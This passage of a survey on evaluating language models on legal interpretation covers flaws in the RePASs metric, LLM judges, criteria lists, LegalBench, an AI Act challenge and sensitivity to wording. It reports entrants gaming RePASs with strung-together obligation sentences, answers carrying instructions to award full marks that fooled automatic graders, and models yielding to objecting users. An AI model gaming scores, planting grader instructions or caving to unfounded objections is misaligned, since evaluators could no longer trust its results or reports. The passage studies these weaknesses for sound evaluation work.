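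3. **Obligation coverage (OC).** A classifier picks out the source sentences that impose obligations. An obligation counts as covered if some sentence of the answer entails it with a probability above 0.7. OC is the share of obligations covered.

The final score is:

RePASs = (E − C + OC + 1) / 3

Suppose an answer has an entailment score of 0.8 and a contradiction score of 0.1, and covers two of four obligations. Its overall score is (0.8 − 0.1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3, or 0.73. The added 1 keeps the result between 0 and 1, but a text unrelated to the rules then gets about 0.33, since it neither follows from them nor contradicts them.

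The scores for the clinic answers assume a perfect checker that reads sections 2, 4 and 9 and treats only section 4 as an obligation. In the copied answer, the first sentence follows from section 4. The second is neither supported nor contradicted, because the rulebook doesn't mention the clinic. E is therefore 0.5, C is 0 and OC is 1, for a score of 0.83. For the short answer, a generous checker would accept section 9 as full support, but the answer doesn't restate the duty in section 4. E is therefore 1, C is 0 and OC is 0, for a score of 0.67.

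The wrong answer gets the best score, and it would get a perfect 1.00 if it left out the verdict. The formula doesn't include the question, so the metric doesn't measure whether an answer addresses it.

### How entrants raised the score

The RIRAG-2025 competition used RePASs to rank written answers to financial questions like those in ObliQA. Chasandras and colleagues exploited the formula to test it. They ran the metric's obligation classifier on the passages their search had found, joined the resulting sentences, and submitted them as answers. These answers scored 0.947, well above those of the human experts.

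| Answers | E | C | OC | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top entry | 0.987 | 0.062 | 0.993 | 0.973 |
| Second entry | 0.986 | 0.065 | 0.991 | 0.971 |
| Obligations strung together | 0.986 | 0.096 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Human experts | 0.837 | 0.260 | 1.000 | 0.859 |
| Readable answers, refined with the metric | 0.446 | 0.031 | 0.502 | 0.639 |
| GPT-4o baseline | 0.769 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.583 |
| Obligations reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 0.375 | 0.110 | 0.423 | 0.562 |

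Chasandras and colleagues suspect that the other entries that scored above the human level tricked the metric too. When they had GPT-4o-mini reword each obligation as part of an answer, the score dropped below the baseline, so RePASs is also very sensitive to style. Their best readable answers scored 0.639. They optimised these against the metric too, by generating several answers, keeping the one with the highest RePASs, deleting sentences that seemed to contradict the source and inserting missing obligations.

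The experts' results show that the checker makes mistakes as well. Gokhan and colleagues report a RePASs of 0.81 for expert answers, somewhat below the competition's figure, with a contradiction score of 0.33. Experts are unlikely to contradict the rules that often. The metric uses the strongest apparent contradiction from any source sentence, so a longer source gives the checker more chances to find a contradiction where there is none.

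A metric without a gold answer can only measure how the answer relates to its source text. In the competition, that text was whatever the system had retrieved, so a system that failed to retrieve section 9 would lose no points for leaving it out. RePASs can help flag unsupported sentences for human review, but ranking the systems also requires checking that their answers reach the right conclusion.

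### An LLM judge with a gold answer

An LLM judge can be given the question, the gold answer and the model's answer. If it is told to check the verdict first, it should fail the copied answer and pass the short one. A stricter judge might also fail the short answer, which omits section 2.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) shows the effect of such strictness on a test of regulatory questions. Its judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. In 10.8% of cases the judge rejected an answer that the humans accepted, for example because it was correct but less specific than the gold answer. In 0.9% it accepted an answer that the humans rejected. GPT-4o therefore scored 62% with the judge and 72% with the humans. The raters were two of the paper's authors, not lawyers, though they had the official answers and the relevant documents.

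A gold answer also gives the judge only one line of reasoning to compare with. In BenGER, the judge and the human graders disagreed most about presentation and about results reached through different reasoning. In *SoK*, a survey of ways to grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) describes a related problem in Akarajaradwong and colleagues' study of Thai bar exam essays. On a point that the grading rules left open, 22 of 26 LLM judges gave scores in or near the range of the majority of examiners. None reproduced the minority's reading, which was also defensible.

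Judges still do much better with reference material. In *GradeLegal* (2026), another study in Nagl's survey, giving the judge a sample solution and a marking scheme raised its agreement with human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 on criminal-law scripts and from 0.58 to 0.91 on public-law scripts. The effect depends on the model, and the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement.

### Criteria lists

A criteria list, often called a rubric, breaks the expected answer into points that the judge checks one at a time. A list for the clinic might contain four:

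- The answer concludes that the clinic complied (3 points).
- It applies the 120-hour limit for small holders (1 point).
- It states the general duty to report a data loss (1 point).
- It explains that loss of access counts as data loss (1 point).

With partial credit, the score is points earned divided by points available. The copied answer gets 1/6, or 17%, for stating the duty, and the short answer gets 4/6, or 67%. With all-or-nothing scoring, an answer passes only if it meets every criterion, so both fail.

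| Method | Copied answer (wrong) | Short answer (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of word counts | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| RePASs, perfect checker | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| LLM judge with gold answer, verdict first | Incorrect | Correct |
| Criteria list, partial credit | 17% | 67% |
| Criteria list, all-or-nothing | Fail | Fail |

Whether the short answer should fail depends on what the user needs. A clinic manager may only want the deadline, while a lawyer may need the full chain of clauses. For *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys wrote lists in which each criterion is necessary and all of them together are sufficient. If the makers of the clinic test decided that the first two criteria met that standard, they would delete the others and the short answer would pass.

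Counting points earned and counting fully correct answers can give very different results for the same model. Legal Research Bench has 413 questions on US law, with an average of 9.4 criteria each. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the 13 models tested, earned 85.4% of the available points but gave a fully correct answer to only 42.9% of the questions. Across all models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one criterion worth three points, the weight used for central legal conclusions. Another 4.3% met every criterion but failed because a cited web address was invalid or did not lead to the authority claimed.

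All-or-nothing scoring suits work where one missed exception makes the advice wrong, but the score also depends on how many criteria the test's makers divide the answer into. In Legal Research Bench, the pass rate fell from 41.8% on questions with six or fewer criteria to 15.2% on those with 13 or more. Some of the questions with more criteria are surely harder, but pass rates from lists of different lengths still can't be compared directly.

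One compromise is to cap the marks for a wrong conclusion. *NitiBench+* (2026) uses the Thai Bar's scale, on which an answer with the wrong conclusion gets at most 4 out of 10, however good its reasoning. An answer with the right conclusion but unusable reasoning gets at most 1. On this scale, the copied answer could not score above 4, and the short answer would get some marks for its reasoning as well as its verdict.

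The wording and weights of the criteria need as much care as the gold answer. *LexRubric* (2026) tells its experts not to test the same legal point twice, because one mistake would then lose points twice. *PLawBench* (2026) tells its judge to look for wording identical or substantially identical to the wording in the list. A judge that applied this too literally might reject "by Saturday at 09:00" where the list has "120 hours".

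Deducting the same number of points for every error can also understate a fatal one. Baral had a judge score clauses on a ten-point scale, deducting one point per legal error, and clauses with reversed legal force still averaged 6.69. The average was 4.72 when "may" replaced "must", but 8.02 when "must" replaced "may", although adding a duty can matter as much as removing one.

Benchmark makers may need several attempts to make a scoring checklist suitably strict. The first checklist in *LegalScope* (2026) gave too many answers the top score, and a stricter version penalized ordinary omissions too heavily. The final version kept a high standard for the top score but removed some of the rules that lowered the whole score for a single omission.

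### How well judges agree with lawyers

Drozdov and colleagues compared three LLM judges with three attorneys on 341 criteria. GPT-5.4, the judge they chose, agreed with the attorneys' majority on 87.4% of the criteria, while the attorneys agreed with one another on 83.4%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.72 for the judge and 0.64 for the attorneys. Nagl points out that this comparison favours the judge, because a majority's verdicts are more consistent than an individual's.

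Marking a whole essay is harder than checking a single criterion. The BenGER judge's marks correlated at 0.76 with the average of three blind human graders, and its kappa for pass or fail was 0.60. It was off by 10.8 points out of 100 on average, which is respectable given that the highest and lowest human marks for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average. But the correlation dropped to 0.64 on solutions written by models, which are the ones a benchmark has to mark. Nagl and colleagues also tested whether a judge could replace a human grader. Their main judge passed on human-written solutions but failed on model-written ones. The sample had only 45 solutions, 15 of them by models.

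In other studies, agreement between model judges and experts varies widely. For *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. The model judge's kappa with the experts on the predicted outcome was 0.45, which is moderate. Its correlations with them on four aspects of quality ranged from 0.45 for factual consistency to 0.77 for verdict consistency. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), Korean lawyers and ten models checked whether answers covered each issue and resolved it correctly. Strong Gemini and GPT models agreed well with the lawyers, but weaker open models did not.

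Model judges agree with one another much more easily than with humans, but agreement among them is weaker evidence that their scores are right. The four judges in *Magis-Bench* (2026) ranked models almost identically, with a score of 0.984 where 1 is perfect agreement, but this doesn't show whether a lawyer would have ranked them the same way. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), on human rights cases, measured both kinds of agreement. Agreement on how comprehensive an answer was reached 0.41 among its three judges and only 0.09 among its three human annotators. Each judge's scores correlated weakly with the human average, between 0.16 and 0.33. The judges clearly shared a standard that the humans did not, although the humans disagreed so much that there was little consensus for a judge to match.

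The most worrying case comes from an exam for Poland's procurement appeals board. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave GPT-4o the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, then had it mark three judgments written by other models. GPT-4o gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examining committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors, according to Nagl. GPT-4o is an old model and three judgments are a very small sample, but the case shows that a model can miss a fatal mistake even when it has a detailed marking guide.

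### Length, model family and repeated runs

LLM judges tend to favour long answers, and lawyers may too. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 attorneys marked work that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. The attorneys recovered the intended order almost perfectly when they chose between two answers (0.91), but barely when they scored answers against lists of criteria (0.15). But the better answers were usually longer. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers reversed which answer was longer and estimated that about 66% of the attorneys' above-chance preference for the better work was associated with length. This is not necessarily all bias, because good legal work may need more words.

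In Legal Research Bench, models with longer answers also tended to score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words, against 536 for the gold answers. But GPT-5.5 came second with about 990 words, so the pattern probably arises more because stronger models write longer answers than because length itself is rewarded. The BenGER judge gave many answers of over 2,000 words low marks for legal analysis, which suggests that specific criteria can limit the reward for padding.

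These studies provide only weak evidence that judges favour their own model family. Drozdov and colleagues conclude that their judges showed no such leniency, because each judge agreed least with the attorneys on answers from its own provider's models. But low agreement doesn't rule out leniency, since a judge that scored those answers too highly would also disagree with the attorneys. BenGER provides better evidence against favouritism, because five other judges, from several providers, ranked the 12 systems in nearly the same order as the main judge, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.97.

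The same judge can also give the same answer a different mark on another run. In Baral's test, repeating the run changed the judge's sensitivity to reversed clauses by only 0.002, whereas replacing the detailed guide to error types with a bare instruction raised it from 0.42 to 0.69. These figures are averages over hundreds of clauses, with five runs for each, so individual verdicts could have flipped without noticeably changing them.

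### Checking a judge

A tester should have lawyers mark a sample of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. It makes sense to oversample the answers the judge rejected. In *Beyond Case Law*, humans found about 28% of the rejected answers acceptable, but only 1.4% of the accepted answers unacceptable. The sample still needs many accepted answers, because the errors in the Polish exam were all undeserved high marks.

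The sample results then have to be scaled up to the whole test. Suppose a judge passes 800 of 1,000 answers and fails 200. Lawyers mark 50 of each and overturn two passes and ten failures. That implies 32 wrong passes (4% of 800) and 40 wrong failures (20% of 200). The judge's error rate is therefore about 7%, not the 12% found in the sample, and about 808 answers are correct. More than one lawyer should also mark some of the same answers, because the judge's agreement with the lawyers means little unless we know how far they agree with each other.

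Nagl recommends testing the judge on answers whose results are known in advance. An empty answer or a copy of the facts should score near zero, and the gold answer should score high. Adding padding or an invented citation should not raise the mark, and removing the decisive reason should lower it. For the clinic, a tester could add the copied answer and check that it fails. An answer containing an instruction to award full marks is also a useful test. In a study of automatic graders by Li, Filippov and colleagues, which Nagl cites, such attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time on average.

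Finally, the tester should run the judge several times on the same answers and count how many verdicts change, then repeat this with reworded instructions and with a second judge model. The tester should count wrong passes and wrong failures separately, because they can cancel out in an average. The tester must also repeat the whole check when the provider updates the judge. Nagl cites work in which updates shifted a judge's severity by as much as 133 points out of 1,000, enough to make a model appear to improve when only the judge had changed.

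## Testing whether a model interprets a clause correctly

A question about what a clause means can test four different abilities: quoting the clause, restating it in other words, settling what a vague or ambiguous term covers, and applying the clause to facts. In the invented rulebook, section 9 gives a holder with fewer than ten staff 120 hours to report a data loss. A tester could ask about it in any of these ways:

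| Ability | Question about section 9 | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting | What deadline does section 9 set? | 120 hours |
| Restating | Explain section 9 to a clinic manager. | If fewer than ten people work for you, you have five days to report, not three |
| Resolving a term | Does a part-time nurse count as one member of "staff"? | The text doesn't settle it |
| Applying | A clinic has eight full-time staff. How long does it have? | 120 hours |

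The first and last questions have the same answer, so a model that only copies the number from section 9 would get both right. A question about a clinic with exactly ten staff would test application better, because the answer is then 72 hours and the copied number is wrong.

Vague terms cause the most trouble. Suppose a second clinic has seven full-time and four half-time staff, which makes eleven people but only nine full-time jobs. A report it makes after 96 hours is late if "staff" means people, but on time if it means full-time jobs. Two competent lawyers could disagree about this, and a benchmark with one gold answer would mark one of them wrong.

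### Yes/no questions and LegalBench

LegalBench mostly uses short questions with fixed answers. These can still require legal reasoning, as in an example from Guha and colleagues. A company sells mainly in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida, and the model must say where its "principal place of business" is. The US Supreme Court has held that a company's principal place of business is where its senior officers direct it, so the answer is California. A model has to know this rule and recognise that the location of the headquarters matters here, rather than the sales or the factory.

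The company Vals AI tests new models on the tasks that Guha and colleagues collected. On 13 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first of 151 models with 88.6%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.5% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.3%. GPT-3.5 scored 64.4%, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o 82.2%, and GPT-5 86.0%.

The top 53 models on LegalBench are within five points of one another, so the benchmark no longer separates strong models well. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model on Legal Research Bench, is only 53rd on LegalBench with 83.6%. Gemini 4 Argon leads both LegalBench and Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, which has agents complete legal work with documents and spreadsheets, but it passes only 27.1% of the HLAB tasks. The two benchmarks measure different things, but a buyer who saw only the LegalBench score could easily expect too much of the model.

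Butler and Butler argue that the vast majority of LegalBench's data is fairly trivial classification. One of their examples is the question of whether a clause grants a licence to a licensee and its affiliates. A model can often answer such questions by recognising typical wording. Butler and Butler were introducing a rival benchmark, but their criticism is right about many of the tasks that only require identifying a clause's type.

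A yes/no question can still test interpretation. "Does section 9 set a deadline?" is trivial, but "Does a clinic with exactly ten staff get 120 hours?" tests whether the model noticed the words "fewer than". However, a yes/no answer doesn't show why the model chose it, and a model that guesses gets about half of a balanced set of questions right. The overall LegalBench score also averages interpretation with five other kinds of task, so it doesn't measure interpretation alone.

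Even the free-response questions can have debatable gold answers. One asks where the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. Vals AI marks an answer incorrect because it points mainly to Rule 5, on serving later papers, and mentions Rule 4 only in passing. Rule 4 covers the first notice of a lawsuit, and Vals AI acknowledges that the question only implies this kind of notice.

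### Entailment questions

In an entailment question, the model under test performs the same task as the entailment checks used in scoring. ContractNLI (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) gives the model a non-disclosure agreement and a statement. The model has to decide whether the contract entails the statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it, and point to the passages that justify the decision.

Three statements about the clinic's rulebook show how this works:

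- "A holder with six staff has 120 hours to report." The rulebook entails this.
- "A holder with ten staff has 120 hours to report." The rulebook contradicts this.
- "A holder must tell its patients about a data loss." The rulebook doesn't mention this.

The last kind of statement is especially useful because many laws require organisations to tell the people affected, so a model that relies on privacy law learned in training may answer that the statement is true. ContractNLI and LegalBench can therefore also test rule sensitivity.

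Entailment questions are a good test of whether a model can restate a clause, because the statement can paraphrase the clause or change one detail of it. They can also test whether the model can apply the clause, if the statement contains facts. But the test's author has already chosen which statement to check, whereas in practice a clinic manager asks an open question and the adviser has to notice that the number of staff matters.

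### Open questions about the AI Act

The 2026 challenge run by Virgolin and colleagues used open-ended questions about the EU's AI Act. Other tests on the Act use multiple-choice questions or, like AIReg-Bench, ask for compliance verdicts. One author prepared the 110 questions and a second reviewed them. Some are edited versions of questions that GPT-5.4-mini generated from random passages, and the author discarded the other generated questions. While writing, the author could see how off-the-shelf models answered each question and how an LLM judge marked the answers. This helps catch unclear marking criteria, but it also means the criteria partly reflect how a few models behave.

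The organisers contacted about 50 companies, university labs and individuals, and five each entered a purpose-built assistant. None of the five saw the benchmark questions in advance. For comparison, the organisers ran three off-the-shelf systems: GPT-5.5 with web search, an older model with built-in search, and GPT-5.5 with basic retrieval, which fetched five excerpts from the Act for each question.

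The table gives results in percent. "Fully correct" means an answer met every criterion for its question. All columns except the last are from the first mode, in which the user simply asks the question.

| System | Criteria met | Fully correct | Right article | Right sub-paragraph | Overall | Fully correct, second mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharos Labs | 95.4 | 89.1 | 95.4 | 93.9 | 92 | 86.4 |
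| Ansvar AI | 95.1 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 87 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.5, basic retrieval | 95.4 | 89.4 | 98.5 | 90.5 | 84 | 89.1 |
| GPT-5.5, web search | 94.4 | 89.1 | 99.1 | 89.7 | 83 | 84.8 |
| Antifragile AI | 89.7 | 81.2 | 92.4 | 70.8 | 76 | 80.0 |
| Older model, built-in search | 83.8 | 70.9 | 83.0 | 53.6 | 71 | 76.7 |
| Anonymous company | 88.7 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 67.7 | 65 | 85.2 |
| Anonymous university lab | 71.5 | 62.7 | 87.5 | 66.0 | 61 | 61.8 |

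The overall score is the geometric mean of eight measures (the eighth root of their product), rounded here to whole numbers. Four of the measures are in the table, and the others are the brevity of the answer, the number of surplus citations, tone and speed. One low value pulls down the overall score. The university lab's system, for example, scored only 15.9 for speed, because a system loses one point on that measure for each second of waiting.

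Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI were the only entrants to beat all three off-the-shelf systems overall, but little of their advantage came from better interpretation. GPT-5.5 with basic retrieval met as many criteria as Pharos Labs and gave slightly more fully correct answers. Pharos Labs won because its answers were shorter and had fewer unnecessary citations. Those differences are worth paying for if staff have to check every citation, but a buyer who only wants to know what the Act means would do about as well with GPT-5.5 and basic retrieval.

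Every system found the right article more often than the right sub-paragraph. The gap was 1.5 points for Pharos Labs and 29 for the older model. Exceptions are often in their own sub-paragraph, so a user who looks up the cited article may still have to search for the part that matters. Citing well and answering well are also largely separate skills, with a correlation of only 0.18 across all the answers.

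Some citation failures may be due to the gold list. In both modes, all eight systems missed at least one expected citation on a question about AI systems that interact directly with people. The list required paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 50. Paragraph 1 covers such systems and contains its own exception, while paragraph 4 is about deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. An expert could reasonably leave out paragraph 4.

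Tone did not distinguish good systems from bad ones, because 99.2% of the tone judgments were passes and the weakest systems sounded as professional as the best.

### What happens when the user objects

In the second mode, the question comes at the end of a fixed conversation about the Act. After the system answers, the user replies that the answer seems wrong and may contain hallucinations, then asks the same question again. Only the second answer counts. Language models tend to give in to users who disagree with them, so the objection might lower scores.

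Scores fell only a little for most of the strong systems. GPT-5.5 with basic retrieval hardly changed, while Pharos Labs, Ansvar AI and GPT-5.5 with web search each gave 3 to 5 fewer fully correct answers out of 110. Two weaker systems improved, the older model from 70.9% to 76.7% and the anonymous company's assistant from 80.6% to 85.2%. Virgolin and colleagues suggest that when the first answer is poor, the objection gives the system a chance to correct it.

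The objection is also mild, since the user gives no reason, proposes no other answer and invites the system to reason again. Earlier correct statements about the Act in the conversation may also have helped the system. A harder version for the clinic would have the user insist on a specific error, such as "Section 9 adds 120 hours to the 72, so the clinic has eight days." The test should also include correct objections, because otherwise an assistant that never changes its answer would get full marks.

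### Telling a model's error from an author's preference

A human reviewer checked 50 of the judge's decisions and agreed with all of them. Only 35 were about whether an answer was correct, and the other 15 were about tone. Even if the 35 were a simple random sample, agreement on all of them would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 8%. The judge was also instructed never to question the criteria, so the check shows that it applied the criteria as written, but not that the criteria were right.

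The systems most often failed a question about whether an AI system is high-risk if it structures or deduplicates information for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The criterion requires a clear "no" and lists "not necessarily" as a fail. Eight systems were each tested in two modes and judged three times per mode, and 45 of the 48 judgments were fails.

Under Article 6 of the Act, a system for a use listed in Annex III is normally high-risk, but not if it only performs a narrow procedural task. The Act's recitals list structuring data and detecting duplicates as examples, which supports the answer "no". But such a system is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if its task is narrow. The question doesn't rule out profiling, so "not necessarily" is legally defensible and arguably more accurate than "no". The fixed conversation in the second mode states the profiling exception a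 few turns before the question.

Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that this criterion may partly reflect the annotator's preference. They assumed that users want an unambiguous answer. That assumption is reasonable for a busy compliance officer, who would probably be best served by "No, unless it profiles people." But it makes the criterion a test of decisiveness more than of knowledge of the Act. A better criterion would require the model to state that such a system is not high-risk unless it profiles people, however the answer begins.

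By contrast, the question about the gas-supply contractor, which accounted for 39 of the 48 fails, revealed a real omission. The contractor both rebrands an AI system and uses it, so it may have duties as a provider and as a deployer (the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system). The criterion requires both sets of duties, but Pharos Labs' assistant named only the provider's. A contractor that relied on the answer could miss legal duties.

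A tester can separate the two kinds of failure by showing a second expert the law and the rejected answer, but not the gold answer. If the expert accepts the answer, the criterion probably needs changing. The questions that nearly every system fails are a good place to start, because strong systems rarely all make the same mistake on a clear rule.

The disputed criterion has little effect on the ranking, because nearly every system lost the mark, but it has more effect on the absolute scores. A similar question, about detecting decision-making patterns, also treats "not necessarily" as a fail and accounted for 43 fails. Together the two questions can lower a system's score by 1.8 points, more than the 1.2 points that separate the four best systems on fully correct answers.

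### Why every gold answer needs a date

The gold answers in the challenge follow the AI Act as it stood on 1 May 2026, but testing continued until about mid-August, after the AI Omnibus had entered into force on 27 July. A system with web search could therefore have found the newer law, and the instructions for the off-the-shelf systems didn't mention the cut-off date. One question is whether the Act fully applies to high-risk systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, and new deadlines could easily change the answer.

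An amendment can reverse a gold answer. In the clinic's case, suppose the regulator lowers the limit in section 9 from ten staff to five. The clinic has eight staff, so it no longer gets 120 hours to report, and a report after 96 hours is now late. The gold answer changes from "complies" to "violates", even though the facts and the wording of the question are the same.

The correct answer can depend on both the date of the version of the law and the date of the events. If the clinic found its records locked before the amendment, the old limit may still apply, depending on the transitional rules. A good item therefore states both dates in the question and stores the text of the clauses as they stood. When a law changes, the test's makers can find the affected items by their gold clauses and rewrite them or keep them as questions about the earlier law.

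If a question specifies a date, a model makes a mistake when it answers from a version of the law that was no longer in force on that date. Without a specified date, the same answer may only mean that the model and the test's author used different versions of the law.

### Answering without the text

A question about what a rule means also tests memory if the model isn't given the rule's text. *Swiss-Bench SBP-002* (Uenal, 2026) tested ten models without giving them the rule text, using 395 items about Swiss law and regulation in German, French and Italian. Three LLM judges graded each answer by majority vote. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, answered 38.2% of the items correctly, and the weakest, Mistral Large 3, answered 12.9% correctly.

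The kind of question made an even bigger difference than the model:

| Type of question | Items | Correct, average of ten models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal translation | 30 | 72.3 |
| Case analysis | 35 | 69.4 |
| Telling Swiss law from similar foreign law | 58 | 39.5 |
| Statutory interpretation | 46 | 12.6 |
| Spotting false legal claims | 63 | 8.3 |
| Questions about regulations | 104 | 7.5 |
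| Finding gaps in compliance | 59 | 6.4 |

The question format probably explains much of why case analysis looks far easier than statutory interpretation. Case questions have two possible outcomes, such as approving or dismissing a claim, so a guess is right about half the time, which is not true of interpretation questions.

The scoring formula also makes closed-book answers look worse. Each judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for legal accuracy (A), citations (C) and completeness (K), and the score is:

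S = 0.5A + 0.3C + 0.2K

An answer is correct if S is at least 0.8. An answer that states the law perfectly and completely but cites no correct provisions gets 0.5 + 0 + 0.2, or 0.7, and counts only as partly correct. A model can therefore interpret a rule correctly and still miss the threshold because it doesn't supply the right article number. This is a fair standard for an adviser who has to cite sources, but it makes the benchmark a poor measure of interpretation alone.

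Models probably also do better on laws that people discuss widely. They averaged 44.2% correct on federal law, including the data protection act and the code of obligations, but only 8.0% on rules from FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator. Some of this gap may come from the different mix of question types in the two areas.

An independent Swiss lawyer checked 100 of the German reference answers and found no legal errors, but rated 27 only partly correct. In 13 of these, the citation lacked a page or margin number. The other 14 didn't make the difference between Swiss and German law explicit enough.

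These scores are probably well below what the best models can do now. Uenal left out some of the strongest models available in March 2026 because of cost and time, and included GPT-4o, a 2024 model. None of the ten models could search for the rules. The results are a good reason not to rely on a model's memory for specialised regulations, but they don't show how well it would interpret the same rules if it were given the text.

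### When a different wording gets a different answer

A model that understands a clause should give the same answer when the tester rewords the question. This consistency became a practical issue in the United States, where judges often consider how ordinary speakers would understand a legal term. In a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered an in-ground trampoline, Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning.

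Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench* (first titled *Not ready for the bench*), tested whether models are reliable enough for this. They used 138 short scenarios about insurance claims from an earlier study of more than 1,300 people, which collected about 30 answers per scenario. In one, a policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. An artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Only 17% of respondents thought the policy covered this, but GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered".

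The researchers gave 15 models each scenario in nine wordings. Some reversed the order of "yes" and "no", some asked whether the claim was *not* covered, and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. These changes should not have affected a model's judgment about whether the claim was covered. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, only nine produced the same judgment in all nine wordings. Three models gave the same answer to every scenario under the basic wording, regardless of the policy's terms.

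Requiring nine identical judgments is a strict test. One wording asks whether the model disagrees that the person is not covered, which confuses people too. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were consistent in only a third of cases. GPT-4 did much better than most, giving the same judgment on at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios.

Agreement with people was moderate at best. Under the basic wording, GPT-4's probabilities explained 60% of the variation in how many people said "covered" (R² = 0.60). With the cut-off that best fit the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

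Whether 83% is good enough depends on the alternative. Purushothama and colleagues think a judge should hesitate to rely on a tool that is wrong about one time in six. *Traditional and Computational Canons* (Martínez, 2025) reports similar figures for GPT-4 on terms from real US cases, but reaches a more favourable conclusion. Martínez compared models with judges who used dictionaries and traditional rules of interpretation, and found that the models predicted what most people would say about as well as the judges did. Both positions are reasonable, since a judge has to decide the case somehow. But even if models do as well as judges, a party could still keep rewording the question until the model gives the answer that party wants.

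Most of the 15 models were small or had little training beyond reading large amounts of text, because Purushothama and colleagues wanted to test the claim that such reading is enough to teach a model ordinary meaning. Their results are therefore weak evidence about current models. In a 2026 follow-up with new human answers, which Purushothama and colleagues summarise, Petersen and two members of the original team tested GPT-5. With reasoning switched on, its answers were fairly stable across wordings, a large improvement on the earlier models, but they still didn't match human judgments well. A tester therefore needs to measure stability and agreement with human judgments separately.

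Models have also given different answers when the wording stayed the same. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) repeatedly asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 500 questions from real disputes. The models sometimes favoured a different party when asked the same question again, even at the setting meant to make their answers as predictable as possible. Those models are now old, so their rates of instability shouldn't be applied to current ones.

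*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which takes a more favourable view of these tools, criticises an earlier study by Choi for reporting how widely a model's answers vary but not how often the final verdict flips. If a model's confidence that the clinic complied drops from 95% to 70%, its advice stays the same, but a drop from 55% to 45% reverses it. A tester should therefore count flips. For the clinic, a tester could ask "Did it comply?" and "Did it break the rules?" several times each and check that the answers are consistent.

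### When competent lawyers disagree

Even when a model's answers are stable and the judge is careful, the gold answer may not be the only correct one. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking a model for a term's ordinary meaning assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. Most critics have attacked the second assumption, but the first is just as important for a benchmark, because every item with a single gold answer depends on it.

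An experiment with judges shows how far professionals can depart from a gold answer. Klerman and Spamann gave 61 US federal judges a case about a car accident and asked which state's law applied. Kansas law capped the injured passenger's damages for pain and similar harm at $250,000, while Nebraska law would give her the full $750,000. Some judges had to apply a fixed rule, the law of the place of the accident, and others a vague standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took that to mean the state where both people lived.

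The judges chose the researchers' answer 52% of the time, about the same as chance. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same materials to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and both chose that answer every time. A benchmark that treated the researchers' answer as correct would make the models look perfect and the judges incompetent.

Posner and Saran don't draw that conclusion. A standard such as "most significant relationship" gives judges discretion, and a judge who weighs the accident's location more heavily than the parties' homes may be using that discretion properly. Departing from the fixed rule is much harder to defend because the rule leaves little to interpret, although some legal scholars argue that judges should sometimes depart from the letter of a rule to reach a just result. GPT-5's perfect score therefore means that it applied the law correctly under the fixed rule,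 but under the standard it means that GPT-5 agreed with the researchers' reading of a vague phrase.

Models may also give a misleading impression of consensus because their answers vary less than people's. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models and people on 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers were broadly similar to people's but more uniform, and on a few questions the two groups differed sharply. On a question about the detention of immigrants, a randomly chosen model answer was higher than a randomly chosen human answer 94% of the time. Taking the majority answer from five models is therefore a poor substitute for asking five lawyers.

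Choosing an LLM judge for its agreement with experts can build one reading of the marking rules into a benchmark without anyone intending it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), the Thai study in which most LLM judges agreed with the majority of examiners, traces the examiners' disagreement to a gap in the marking rules. The rules didn't specify whether an essay that omits the decisive legal provision should fall into a lower band or only lose marks within its band. If a test's makers choose the LLM judge that agrees best with the examiners as a group, they will also adopt the majority's reading, and any different mark based on the minority's reading will look like an error.

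The second clinic has eleven people but nine full-time jobs, so its result depends on how staff are counted. If the regulator or a court has ruled on how to count them, the tester can use that ruling as the gold answer and record its date. If neither has, the gold answer can be that the text is unclear, together with the result under each reading, which is late if people are counted and on time if full-time jobs are counted. The tester could instead ask a group of lawyers and record how many chose each reading, as the insurance study did with ordinary people. A model would then score well by predicting how the lawyers split rather than by picking the more popular reading.

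Test designers can also remove such items and keep only those on which experts agree. This gives cleaner scores but leaves out many of the questions people consult lawyers about. It is better to report the two groups separately. A wrong answer counts against the model on settled questions, while open questions test whether it identifies more than one reasonable reading of the clause and warns the clinic before the clinic relies on the 120 hours.

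## Testing whether a model can produce a compliant solution

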